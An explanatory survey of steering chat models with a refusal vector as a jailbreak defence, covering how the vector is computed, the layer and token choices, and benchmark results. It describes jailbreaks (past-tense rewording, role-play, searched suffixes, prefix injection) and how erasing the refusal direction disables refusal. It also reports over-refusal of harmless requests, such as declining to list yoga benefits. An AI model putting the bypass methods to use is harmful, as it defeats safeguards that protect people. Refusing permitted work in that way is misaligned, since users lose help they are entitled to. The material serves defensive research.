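# Adding a refusal vector to every input as a defence against jailbreaks

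## What is a refusal direction, and what does adding it to every input mean?

Researchers have found that much of the difference between a chat model answering a request and declining it lies along a single direction in the space of numbers the model computes while reading the request. They call this the refusal direction. Adding a vector in this direction to the model's internal state makes the model decline more often. Doing so on every request is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. This defence takes little compute, but it also makes the model decline requests from people who wanted nothing harmful.

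### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 entries.

Each layer works in two steps. An attention step draws information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a small neural network (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in:

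x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The vector is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern these steps, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

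Every layer reads the running total and adds to it, so a person who controls the model can add to it too. The later layers process that addition the same way they process the rest.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Most of the resulting refusals contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

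A jailbreak changes the wording of a request but not what the person wants. Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. It refuses "How do I make pancakes?", but a user might still get the recipe by asking it to play a grandmother reading aloud from her cookbook, or by asking how people made pancakes in the 1950s. The past-tense version works on real models with real harmful requests. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) argues that refusal training does not carry over to past-tense requests because they look unlike the examples developers use to teach refusal, although it carries over fairly well from one language to another. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples fixes this problem but has no obvious effect on other rewordings.

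Other jailbreaks use automated search to find near-nonsense strings that defeat the refusal when appended to a request. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. It refused 99% of plain harmful instructions, 65% when the prompt told it to begin its reply with "Sure, here's", and 16% when the prompt included a suffix found by search.

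### Concepts as directions

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in that space, and moving a point forward or backward along the direction represents more or less of the concept. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, gives examples, including a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Other candidates are sentiment, gender and grammatical tense.

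The idea that models represent each feature as a single direction remains a hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes that some features do not fit on a single line, and that models probably pack in more features than the space has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If they do, adding the refusal vector also moves the activation slightly along every feature whose direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

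The refusal direction is the direction along which a model's activations on refused prompts differ from its activations on answered prompts. Researchers estimate it by comparing the average activations on the two kinds of prompt. If r is the vector of length 1 in this direction, the dot product r·h measures how far along it an activation h lies.

### The addition formula

The defence consists of one line of arithmetic:

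h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, and v is the refusal vector, a list of numbers the same length as h that points along the refusal direction. The coefficient α is a single number that sets the strength, and h′ is the changed activation that the model carries forward. When α is zero, the model behaves as before, and when α is negative, the activation moves in the opposite direction to v.

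Only the product αv affects the model, so doubling the length of v and halving α changes nothing. Coefficients from different papers are therefore comparable only if the vectors have the same length, and even then one model's activations may be many times larger than another's.

If v points exactly along r, the refusal score changes like this:

r·h′ = r·h + α‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The shift α‖v‖ does not depend on h. A request for a bomb and a request for a banana bread recipe both move by the same distance. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of the method: the addition takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present in a given context, so the same α can leave the model in quite different states.

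Adding the vector changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, because the later layers apply the same weights to a different input. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes its added vectors as "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a network layer adds whatever its input, so a vector that an operator adds at every token of every input is a bias.

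### Where the idea comes from

Turner and colleagues, who did not set out to study refusal, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference while the model wrote something else. With the love-minus-hate vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019), made the model mention weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it. Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by running an optimisation for each one, which took much more computation than running two prompts and subtracting.

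Zou and colleagues set out representation engineering later in 2023. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, divides it into reading, which finds where a concept sits in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to steer the model. In one test, Zou and colleagues tried an early version of the defence. They extracted a direction for harmfulness from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and added it to Vicuna-13B's activations during jailbreak attempts, and the model refused more of the harmful requests. They warned that plain addition could push the model to treat every instruction as harmful, and they preferred a variant that adjusts to the input.

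Later that year, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs and averaged the differences, which reduces the noise in the vector. They steered seven behaviours, including refusal, using a positive multiplier to increase a behaviour and a negative one to decrease it. They tested refusal mostly with multiple-choice questions, where the model picks between an answer that refuses and one that complies.

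In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, one direction was enough to control refusal. When they added the vector, the models refused even harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing.

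That result gave the refusal direction its name, but the name describes the effect of changing the direction, not necessarily what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple label. They also acknowledge that the finding might not hold for larger models or for the proprietary ones that most people use.

### Always-on addition and the alternatives

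Always-on addition, also called unconditional steering, means adding the same refusal vector on every input without checking whether the input is harmful. Other defences against jailbreaks include writing a safety prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), retraining the model on more examples of refusal, and running a separate classifier that screens requests or replies. A more closely related method is conditional steering, in which the operator uses the model's activations on each input to decide whether to add the vector, or how strongly. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* because, they wrote, the plain vector raises refusal "indiscriminately across all inputs".

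Adding the vector to every input is appealing mostly because it is simple. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) treats this method as the basic baseline, since it requires only activation statistics and no additional trained parts. It also adds very little computation, since steering one layer of the smallest Llama 2 takes 4,096 extra additions per token and the model already performs billions of multiplications. The strength is a single number, which an operator can change between requests or set to zero. The method requires access to the model's activations, so it is available to whoever runs the model but not to a customer who uses it through an ordinary interface.

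Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to produce a vector, and ten minutes on two to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, so the time saved is hardly a decisive advantage. A prompt can also work better than a vector. In their multiple-choice test on the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 with no intervention, 0.86 with the refusal vector at multiplier 1, 0.95 with a system prompt asking for refusal, and 0.92 with both. The test had only 50 questions and no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show which defence works better against attacks, but it does suggest that a refusal vector should be compared with a safety prompt.

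By 2026, researchers were often using always-on addition as a baseline for other methods. *PatchBench* (2026) uses it as a control to illustrate that a method can have a high refusal rate on harmful prompts and still noticeably harm performance on harmless ones.

### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

Three measures recur in this research. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, as scored by a specified judge. The refusal rate is the share of prompts, harmful or harmless, that the model refuses. A high refusal rate is desirable for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones, where it is called over-refusal.

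Measured over-refusal depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues found that unsteered Llama 2 13B Chat refused 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction set. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat refused 60.1% of OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of about 1,000 safe but borderline prompts that cautious models often refuse. The models differ in size, but most of the gap surely comes from the prompts.

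Results also depend on the judge, the method used to label replies. The simplest kind searches the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of 12, including "I apologize" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. Others check only the start of the reply. Phrase matching is fast and easy to reproduce, but it does not check whether the rest of the reply is dangerous or even makes sense. The other kind of judge is a classifier, a model trained to label replies safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 2 is a common choice.

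Many papers use both phrase matching and a safety classifier. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses phrase matching to score replies to harmless prompts and Llama Guard 2 to score replies to harmful ones, because a steered model may reply safely to a harmful prompt without using a refusal phrase.

A refusal rate and an attack success rate measured on the same harmful prompts need not add up to 100%. Arditi and colleagues give examples from models whose refusals they had disabled. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model explained that the Earth is round. The reply contains no phrase on the refusal list and the classifier doesn't label it harmful, so it counts towards neither rate. Another model began with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then gave an outline of what it had declined to provide, so its reply counts towards both.

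Steering also carries a particular risk of producing replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers, because too large a coefficient can wreck the text. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) therefore sorts replies to 313 harmful prompts into refusals, harmful answers and degenerate output. Without the third group, a model that produces gibberish may look safe, because gibberish rarely helps anyone do harm. Reading samples by hand partly addresses this problem. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) added a vector to GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and counted refusals by matching phrases that typically open them. The count was 53% on jailbreak prompts, and the researchers judged that effect to be real, but the outputs from two companion tests, including the one on harmless prompts, did not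 pass their inspection.

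## How is the vector computed?

Researchers compute a refusal vector from a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, mostly in one of three ways. They subtract one set's average activation from the other's, find a principal component, or train a classifier. These methods can produce quite different vectors from the same activations. The choice of texts also matters because it determines what the vector represents.

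### Difference of means

Most researchers compute the vector by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 instructions of each kind through the model and recorded the activations at every layer, at each template token after the instruction. Template tokens are the fixed markers that a chat format places around the user's message. The ones after the instruction are the same for every prompt, and by then the model has processed the whole request, so any difference in the activations there comes from the request.

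For each layer and each of these tokens, the vector is

v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ is the average activation over the 128 prompts in a set. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

Averaging cancels whatever varies from prompt to prompt, such as whether a harmful request concerns explosives or fraud, but it preserves any systematic difference between the sets. If the harmful prompts were longer on average, the vector would partly encode length as well as refusal.

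The vector also has a natural scale, because adding it with a coefficient of 1 moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out. It starts by subtracting the overall average h̄ from every activation, then computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

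and takes the unit vector u that makes uᵀCu as large as possible. This vector is the first principal component, the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue.

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) pooled the last-token activations of harmful and benign prompts and used the first principal component as their "safety direction". They left out jailbreak prompts so that they could test the direction on attacks not used to compute it. Before adding the vector, they set all but the largest 5% or so of its entries to zero.

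Once the prompts are pooled, the calculation does not use the labels "harmful" and "benign". The first component therefore separates the two sets only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation. In Shen and colleagues' plots of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and benign prompts are mixed together at layer 4 but form separate clusters in deeper layers, so this condition is more likely to hold there.

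Lee and colleagues applied PCA to matched pairs. They took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and followed each with a refusing opening, such as "Sorry I can't", or a complying one, such as "Sure! Let me". Combining the instructions with 100 openings gave 10,000 pairs. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each opening, subtracted a mean and used the first principal component as the vector.

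It is unclear which mean they subtracted. Their formula, μ = (H⁺ + H⁻)/2, looks like the midpoint of each pair, but they describe it as the mean of all the examples. Subtracting the midpoint removes everything the two texts in a pair share, including the instruction, whereas subtracting the overall mean leaves the differences between instructions in the data.

*EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering, uses the midpoint. It also offers a version that applies PCA directly to the differences h⁺ − h⁻. If the PCA routine first subtracts the mean, as standard PCA does, it removes the difference of means, which is the shift the pairs have in common. It then finds the direction along which the differences vary most.

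*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes another variant, from Zou and colleagues' work. It pairs the pooled activations at random, ignoring the labels, and scales each difference to length 1 before extracting a direction.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "refused" or "answered", from an activation:

p = σ(w·h + b)

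Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the classifier's errors. The weight vector has as many entries as the activation, so an operator can add it to the activation. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) uses a probe trained on refusal labels as a baseline and describes the probe's direction as often more precise than the difference of means.

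Some probes need no training loop. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the Fisher discriminant, which has a formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two sets, and Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much the activations vary inside each set. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks the difference of means in directions where examples of the same kind already vary a lot, because a gap between averages is weak evidence there.

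With 256 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore replaced it with Σ + λI, which adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the result moves from the probe towards the plain difference of means.

Unlike a difference of means, a principal component has length 1 whatever the model, and the length of a trained probe's weights depends on the training settings. With either vector, the coefficient has to make up for differences in scale between models. For example, Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B.

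### A worked example

Suppose an activation had only two entries. The first depends mostly on the length of the prompt and the second on whether the prompt mentions something dangerous. Eight prompts give these activations:

- harmless: (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1), (−5, −1)
- harmful: (9, 5), (9, 3), (−1, 5), (−1, 3)

The harmless average is (0, 0) and the harmful average is (4, 4), so the difference of means is (4, 4), which has length 5.66.

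Within each set, the first entry has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of the difference by its variance, which gives (4/25, 4/1) = (0.16, 4).

For PCA, the gap between the averages adds 4 to every entry of the within-class covariance, so the pooled covariance matrix has rows (29, 4) and (4, 5). Its largest eigenvalue is 29.65, with eigenvector (0.99, 0.16).

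The table scales all three vectors to length 5.66 and adds each one to the average harmless activation, (0, 0).

| Method | Direction (length 1) | Where the harmless average lands |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.99, 0.16) | (5.58, 0.91) |
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | (4.00, 4.00) |
| Fisher probe | (0.04, 1.00) | (0.23, 5.65) |

In this sample the second entry separates the two sets, because it is at most 1 for every harmless prompt and at least 3 for every harmful one. The principal component mostly follows prompt length, which varies most, so adding it leaves the harmless average at 0.91 on the second entry, still among the harmless prompts. The probe almost ignores length. The difference of means includes both length and the second entry, because the harmful prompts happen to be longer.

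Pairing the prompts changes the PCA result if we subtract the midpoint of each pair. Suppose we match (5, 1) with (9, 5), and the other prompts in the same way, so that each harmful prompt is its harmless partner plus (4, 4). Subtracting the midpoints turns every pair into (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the first component becomes (0.71, 0.71), the same direction as the difference of means. If we subtract the overall mean instead, the first component stays at (0.99, 0.16). The ambiguity in Lee and colleagues' formula could therefore matter a lot, depending on how much their instructions vary.

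### The best detector may not be the best vector to add

The probe looks best in the example, and it is the best of the three at telling the sets apart. However, tests on other concepts suggest that a vector that detects a concept well often works poorly when added.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the probe and the difference of means in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the directions that detected best were. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, although that advantage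 shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for probing and steering.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that a linear probe separated two kinds of reasoning step perfectly in Llama 3.1 70B, but reduced tool use less than the difference of means when each was used as a steering vector. The researchers added vectors of equal length to reduce the model's use of tools on 200 maths problems. Average tool use was 0.235 with the difference of means, 1.235 with the probe, and 1.755 with a probe trained on shuffled labels, which should carry no useful information.

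One possible reason is that a probe's weights are fitted to classify activations, which includes discounting noisy entries, so they need not point in the direction in which activations differ between classes. In the worked example, the probe points along (1, 25). Multiplying this by the pooled covariance matrix gives (29 + 100, 4 + 125) = (129, 129), which is the direction of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker give the general form of this identity. The difference of means describes how activations move when the class changes, which is closer to what steering is meant to imitate.

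The gap between methods may be smaller for refusal, which none of this evidence covers. *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that refusal directions from probes and from differences of means are highly but not perfectly aligned.

The largest component of a shift in activations can be a poor match for the refusal direction. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction with the main direction in which alignment training shifts a model's activations. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.18 in Qwen 2.5 7B, because the main direction mostly reflected a shift common to all prompts. Subtracting that common shift raised the values to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

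PCA can do well when it is applied to the right differences. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a paper on steering in general, PCA on the differences between positive and negative examples was the strongest method in the main comparison. Still, the difference of means seems the sensible default for refusal, since it uses the labels and requires no choice about centring.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared it with iterative nullspace projection, a more elaborate use of probes, on five open-weight chat models. This method trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats, producing a set of directions. An operator can then erase an activation's components along these directions, or flip those components so that the activation crosses to the other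 class.

Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as removing the single difference-of-means direction did, and erasing was consistently weaker. Erasing left activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. These findings are about turning refusal off, so they don't show which directions are best for turning it on. They suggest that removing the signs of harmlessness from an activation doesn't by itself make it look harmful.

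### What the two sets contrast

The three calculations all depend on the texts they start from. As a simplification, suppose that an activation is a sum of parts: one common to all prompts, a part a that is present when the request is harmful, and a part r that is present when the model is about to refuse. If a model refuses 98% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, then harmful minus harmless gives

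a + (0.98 − 0.02)r = a + 0.96r

This vector mixes harmfulness and refusal, and the calculation cannot separate them. Arditi and colleagues used this contrast, as did Shen and colleagues with PCA. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses a similar one, comparing prompts the model ought to decline with benign ones.

Another approach sorts prompts by whether the model refuses them. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) subtracts the average activation for prompts the model complied with from the average for prompts it refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does the same with prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. If most of the refused prompts are harmful and most of the others are harmless, this contrast is nearly the same as the previous one.

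*ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids the problem by using only harmful prompts, some refused and some answered, so that a cancels and r remains. Finding enough answered prompts is difficult. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 7B Chat refused 100% of the plain harmful instructions it was given from the AdvBench dataset, so there were no answered prompts to average. When a model does answer some, they may be the milder requests, and the vector would then still contain some harmfulness.

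Lee and colleagues contrast a refusing and an affirming reply to the same harmless request, as does *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). This design keeps the harmfulness of the request out of the vector. But the activations come from text that already contains a refusal, so the vector may represent the wording of an apology more than the decision to refuse.

### Harmfulness vectors and refusal vectors

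A harmfulness vector points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Adding it should make the model treat a request as more dangerous, which may lead it to refuse. A refusal vector points from answering towards refusing, whether or not the model treats the request as harmful. A harmlessness vector computed from prompts is the harmfulness vector reversed, so adding it should make refusal less likely. The name is easy to misread because people also call a model "harmless" when it refuses dangerous requests.

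Zhao and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent harmfulness and refusal separately. At the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token after it, they measured whether an activation was closer to the average for refused harmful prompts or to the average for answered harmless prompts.

The model's mistakes showed whether its activations grouped by harmfulness or by refusal. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered mostly grouped with the other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it refused mostly grouped with the other harmless ones. At the last template token, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction also lowered refusal of harmful prompts, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

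The researchers then computed a harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction and a refusal vector at the last template token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.1. Some of the difference between them might come from reading them at different tokens, so the low similarity alone is weak evidence that they are distinct. Either vector could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness vector and 100% for the refusal vector. The harmfulness vector was much less effective in the other two models.

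A further test separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal vectors. The researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness vector made the model start answering "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left the answer at "No".

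This is good evidence that the vectors do different things, but it doesn't show that the refusal vector leaves the model's judgement of harm untouched. Because "No" is itself a word of refusal, the refusal vector might raise its probability enough to hide a change in judgement. The opposite test on harmful requests helps here, because subtracting the harmfulness vector made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal vector did not.

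Arditi and colleagues' vector is probably better called a refusal vector than a harmfulness vector, at least when it is taken from the last template token. They contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, but they read the activations at the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates.

Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that contrasting refused harmful prompts with refused harmless ones at the last template token may give a vector that does not induce refusal effectively. This fits the simple sum above, because the model refuses both sets of prompts and r therefore cancels.

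### The sign of the vector

A vector with the wrong sign pushes the model towards answering, which would make jailbreaks easier. The order of subtraction sets the sign in a difference of means, but PCA does not determine it. If u is the direction of greatest variance, then so is −u, and the software may return either one. In the worked example, (0.99, 0.16) and (−0.99, −0.16) are equally correct.

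*EasySteer* chooses the sign by projecting both sets onto the component and reversing it if the positive set has the lower average. In the example, the harmful average projects to 4.59 on the first version and −4.59 on the second, while the harmless average projects to 0 on both, so the rule reverses the second. An operator could also add the vector with each sign to a few harmless requests and see which sign produces refusals.

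Papers also differ in the order of subtraction. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, average the activations of about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts and define their refusal vector as safe minus unsafe, the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' order. Adding that vector with a positive coefficient should move a harmful request towards the harmless ones and make the model more likely to answer. Yet they report that adding it made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more. An error in the printed formula or a negative coefficient in the code would explain this. The paper gives no value for the coefficient, so anyone reusing the formula should check the sign first.

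## At which layers, at which tokens and how strongly is it added?

Researchers use a search or a rule of thumb to choose the layer at which to add the refusal vector, and they usually add it at every token. For each model, they have to retune the coefficient that scales the vector.

### Searching for a layer

Arditi and colleagues add each candidate vector at the layer it came from, so choosing a vector also determines the layer. They tested the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they had not used to compute the vectors.

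Writing out a full reply for every candidate and prompt would take a long time, so they looked only at how the reply would begin. Each model opens most refusals in one or two stock ways, so the total probability P that it gives to those opening tokens is a rough estimate of how likely it is to refuse. For Gemma, the list contains only the token "I". The researchers converted P to log-odds:

refusal log-odds = log(P / (1 − P))

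This is 0 when P is 50%, about 4.6 when P is 99% and about −4.6 when P is 1%. They then computed three numbers for each candidate:

- The bypass score is the average refusal log-odds on the harmful prompts after erasing the candidate's direction from the model's activations. A low score means that the model has stopped refusing.
- The induce score is the average refusal log-odds on the harmless prompts after adding the candidate. A high score means that the model has started refusing.
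- The KL score (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much erasing the direction changes the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. It is 0 if nothing changes.

Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those with an induce score above 0, a KL score below 0.1 and a layer in the first 80% of the model. For example, a model might start its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Here" 10% of the time, and erasing the direction might change this to 70% and 30%. The KL divergence would be 0.12 or 0.15, depending on which distribution comes first in the formula, so the candidate would fail. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used a similar search with a limit of 0.2, which this candidate would pass.

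The limit on layers excludes directions close to the model's output that may represent little more than the word "I". Erasing such a direction could stop the model from writing "I" without affecting whatever leads it to refuse.

Across the 13 models, the chosen layer ranged from 26% of the way through the model (layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B) to 78% (layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B). In nine of them, the best vector came from the last template token. The search for the best vector took about an hour for the largest models.

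This procedure suits someone who wants to turn refusal off. The bypass score is of little use to a defender, and the KL score measures the side effects of erasing a direction, not of adding a vector. The induce score is closer to what a defender needs, but the search only requires it to be above 0. The vector selected for Llama 3 70B had an induce score of 0.126, equivalent to a refusal probability of about 53%, while the one selected for Llama 3 8B scored 7.681. A defender using the 70B model might well have preferred a different candidate.

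A better way to choose a vector for this defence would be to add each candidate and score it on how often the model refuses jailbreaks it currently answers and how often it still answers harmless prompts normally. Choosing the candidate with the highest induce score would not work, because that score is higher when the model refuses harmless prompts.

### Searching without reading the reply

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) argue that the opening words of a reply do not reliably show whether it is a refusal. A helpful reply can begin "I can do that!", and a refusal can begin "Here's why I cannot help". Their method compares activations and does not use the text.

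They first find the 10% of layers where the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. Then, for each candidate, they add the vector while the model reads harmless prompts and erase its direction while the model reads harmful ones. The score is

cos(harmless with vector added, harmful) + cos(harmful with direction erased, harmless)

where each term compares average activations at the selected layers. The best candidate is the one that makes harmless prompts look most like harmful ones and vice versa. A defender cares mostly about the first term. Siu and colleagues also exclude late layers and candidates with a high KL score.

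One test of the selection method used a system prompt that made the models refuse everything. When this prompt was present only during selection, the vector chosen for Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as before, and adding it under normal conditions made the model refuse 100% of harmless prompts. Scoring vectors by the opening words of replies could not work with this prompt, because every reply is a refusal.

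They then also used the same system prompt when computing the candidates. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the share of harmless prompts that the vector made the model refuse fell from 63% to 1%. The simple sum in the previous section predicts this drop, because the refusal part cancels when the model refuses both sets of prompts, and no selection method can get it back. But the vector still made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 95% of the harmless prompts, so the cancellation is evidently not always complete.

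### Steering the middle of the model

Another way to find the right layers is to check which tokens a refusal vector promotes. A model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. Multiplying a refusal vector by the same matrix shows which tokens the vector would favour if it reached the output unchanged.

In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B Chat into three groups and projected each group's refusal vectors onto the vocabulary. For layers 10 to 20, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot", along with fragments such as "zas". The earlier and later groups produced no refusal words, so they steered the middle layers. They report that the exact choice of middle layers made little difference.

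This quick check is fairly weak evidence because it used ten tokens per group from one model. *SCANS* adds the vector when a classifier judges the request harmful and subtracts it when the request seems safe, so it is not an always-on method.

*PatchBench* adds the vector throughout the middle half of the model instead of searching for a layer. It reports that this is a strong heuristic for producing refusals and left only the coefficient to tune. The rule agrees well with Arditi and colleagues' search, which chose a layer in the middle half for 12 of 13 models, all but Qwen 72B. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* also uses fixed fractions of the model's depth (36%, 62.5% and 75%) and adds its refusal vector at the earliest of them, layer 14 in both models it tests.

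Adding the vector at one layer can be enough because the residual stream carries it forward to all the later ones. Erasing a direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back, so Arditi and colleagues erased it at every layer. *PatchBench* adds a separate vector at each steered layer, so the additions build up. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rule steers 16 of the 32 layers. If all 16 vectors pointed the same way and the layers did not change them, the total push would be 16 times the coefficient.

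### Where in the layer the direction comes from

Researchers usually compute the refusal vector from the residual stream, but they could instead use only what a single layer adds to the stream.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared the two in several kinds of model, including Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a running memory instead of attention. They varied where the direction came from separately from where they added it, and kept the size of the addition the same. They tested with a jailbreak called prefix injection, which succeeded 98% of the time against both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer, without a defence.

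In these tests, the source of the direction affected attack success much more than where the vector was added. With a direction from the new contribution, attack success in Falcon-Mamba was 6% whether the vector was added to the new contribution or to the residual stream. In Mistral 7B it was 15% when the vector was added to the new contribution and 23% when it was added to the residual stream, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts. With a direction from the residual stream, attack success was 100% in Falcon-Mamba and 48% in Mistral.

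This seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues, who compute their vectors from the residual stream and can make all their models refuse. Strength may partly explain the difference. Bosco and Srinivasan used a push size that suited the direction from the new contribution, and they report that the residual-stream direction can also work, within a narrower range of weaker pushes. The 100% figure also needs caution, because much of the text behind it was probably broken, as explained later in this section. Residual-stream directions may therefore be easier to apply too strongly, which would still be a good reason to try the alternative.

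This defence adds the vector only to prompts that a classifier flags as harmful. With the vector added to every prompt instead, jailbreaks succeeded no more often, but the model refused most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### Every token, or only some

Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every token, including the user's message, the template and each token of the reply as the model generates it. Wang and colleagues do the same, and point out that an operator can then build the addition into the model's weights so that it requires no extra computation.

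An operator could instead add the vector only at the last prompt token. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation there, so the vector affects whether the reply starts with "Sure" or "I cannot". If it starts with "I cannot", the rest of the refusal tends to follow, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. The altered activation also has some influence on later tokens through attention.

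But the vector is not added to the later tokens, so it would do little to stop a model that begins by refusing and then continues "However, I can provide a general outline". It should also degrade a long answer to a harmless request less, because the model continues almost normally once it has started answering.

Another option is to add the vector only at the first few tokens of the reply. This can't change the first token itself, because the model chooses it from the activation at the last prompt token. To influence that choice, an operator has to add the vector at the last prompt token too.

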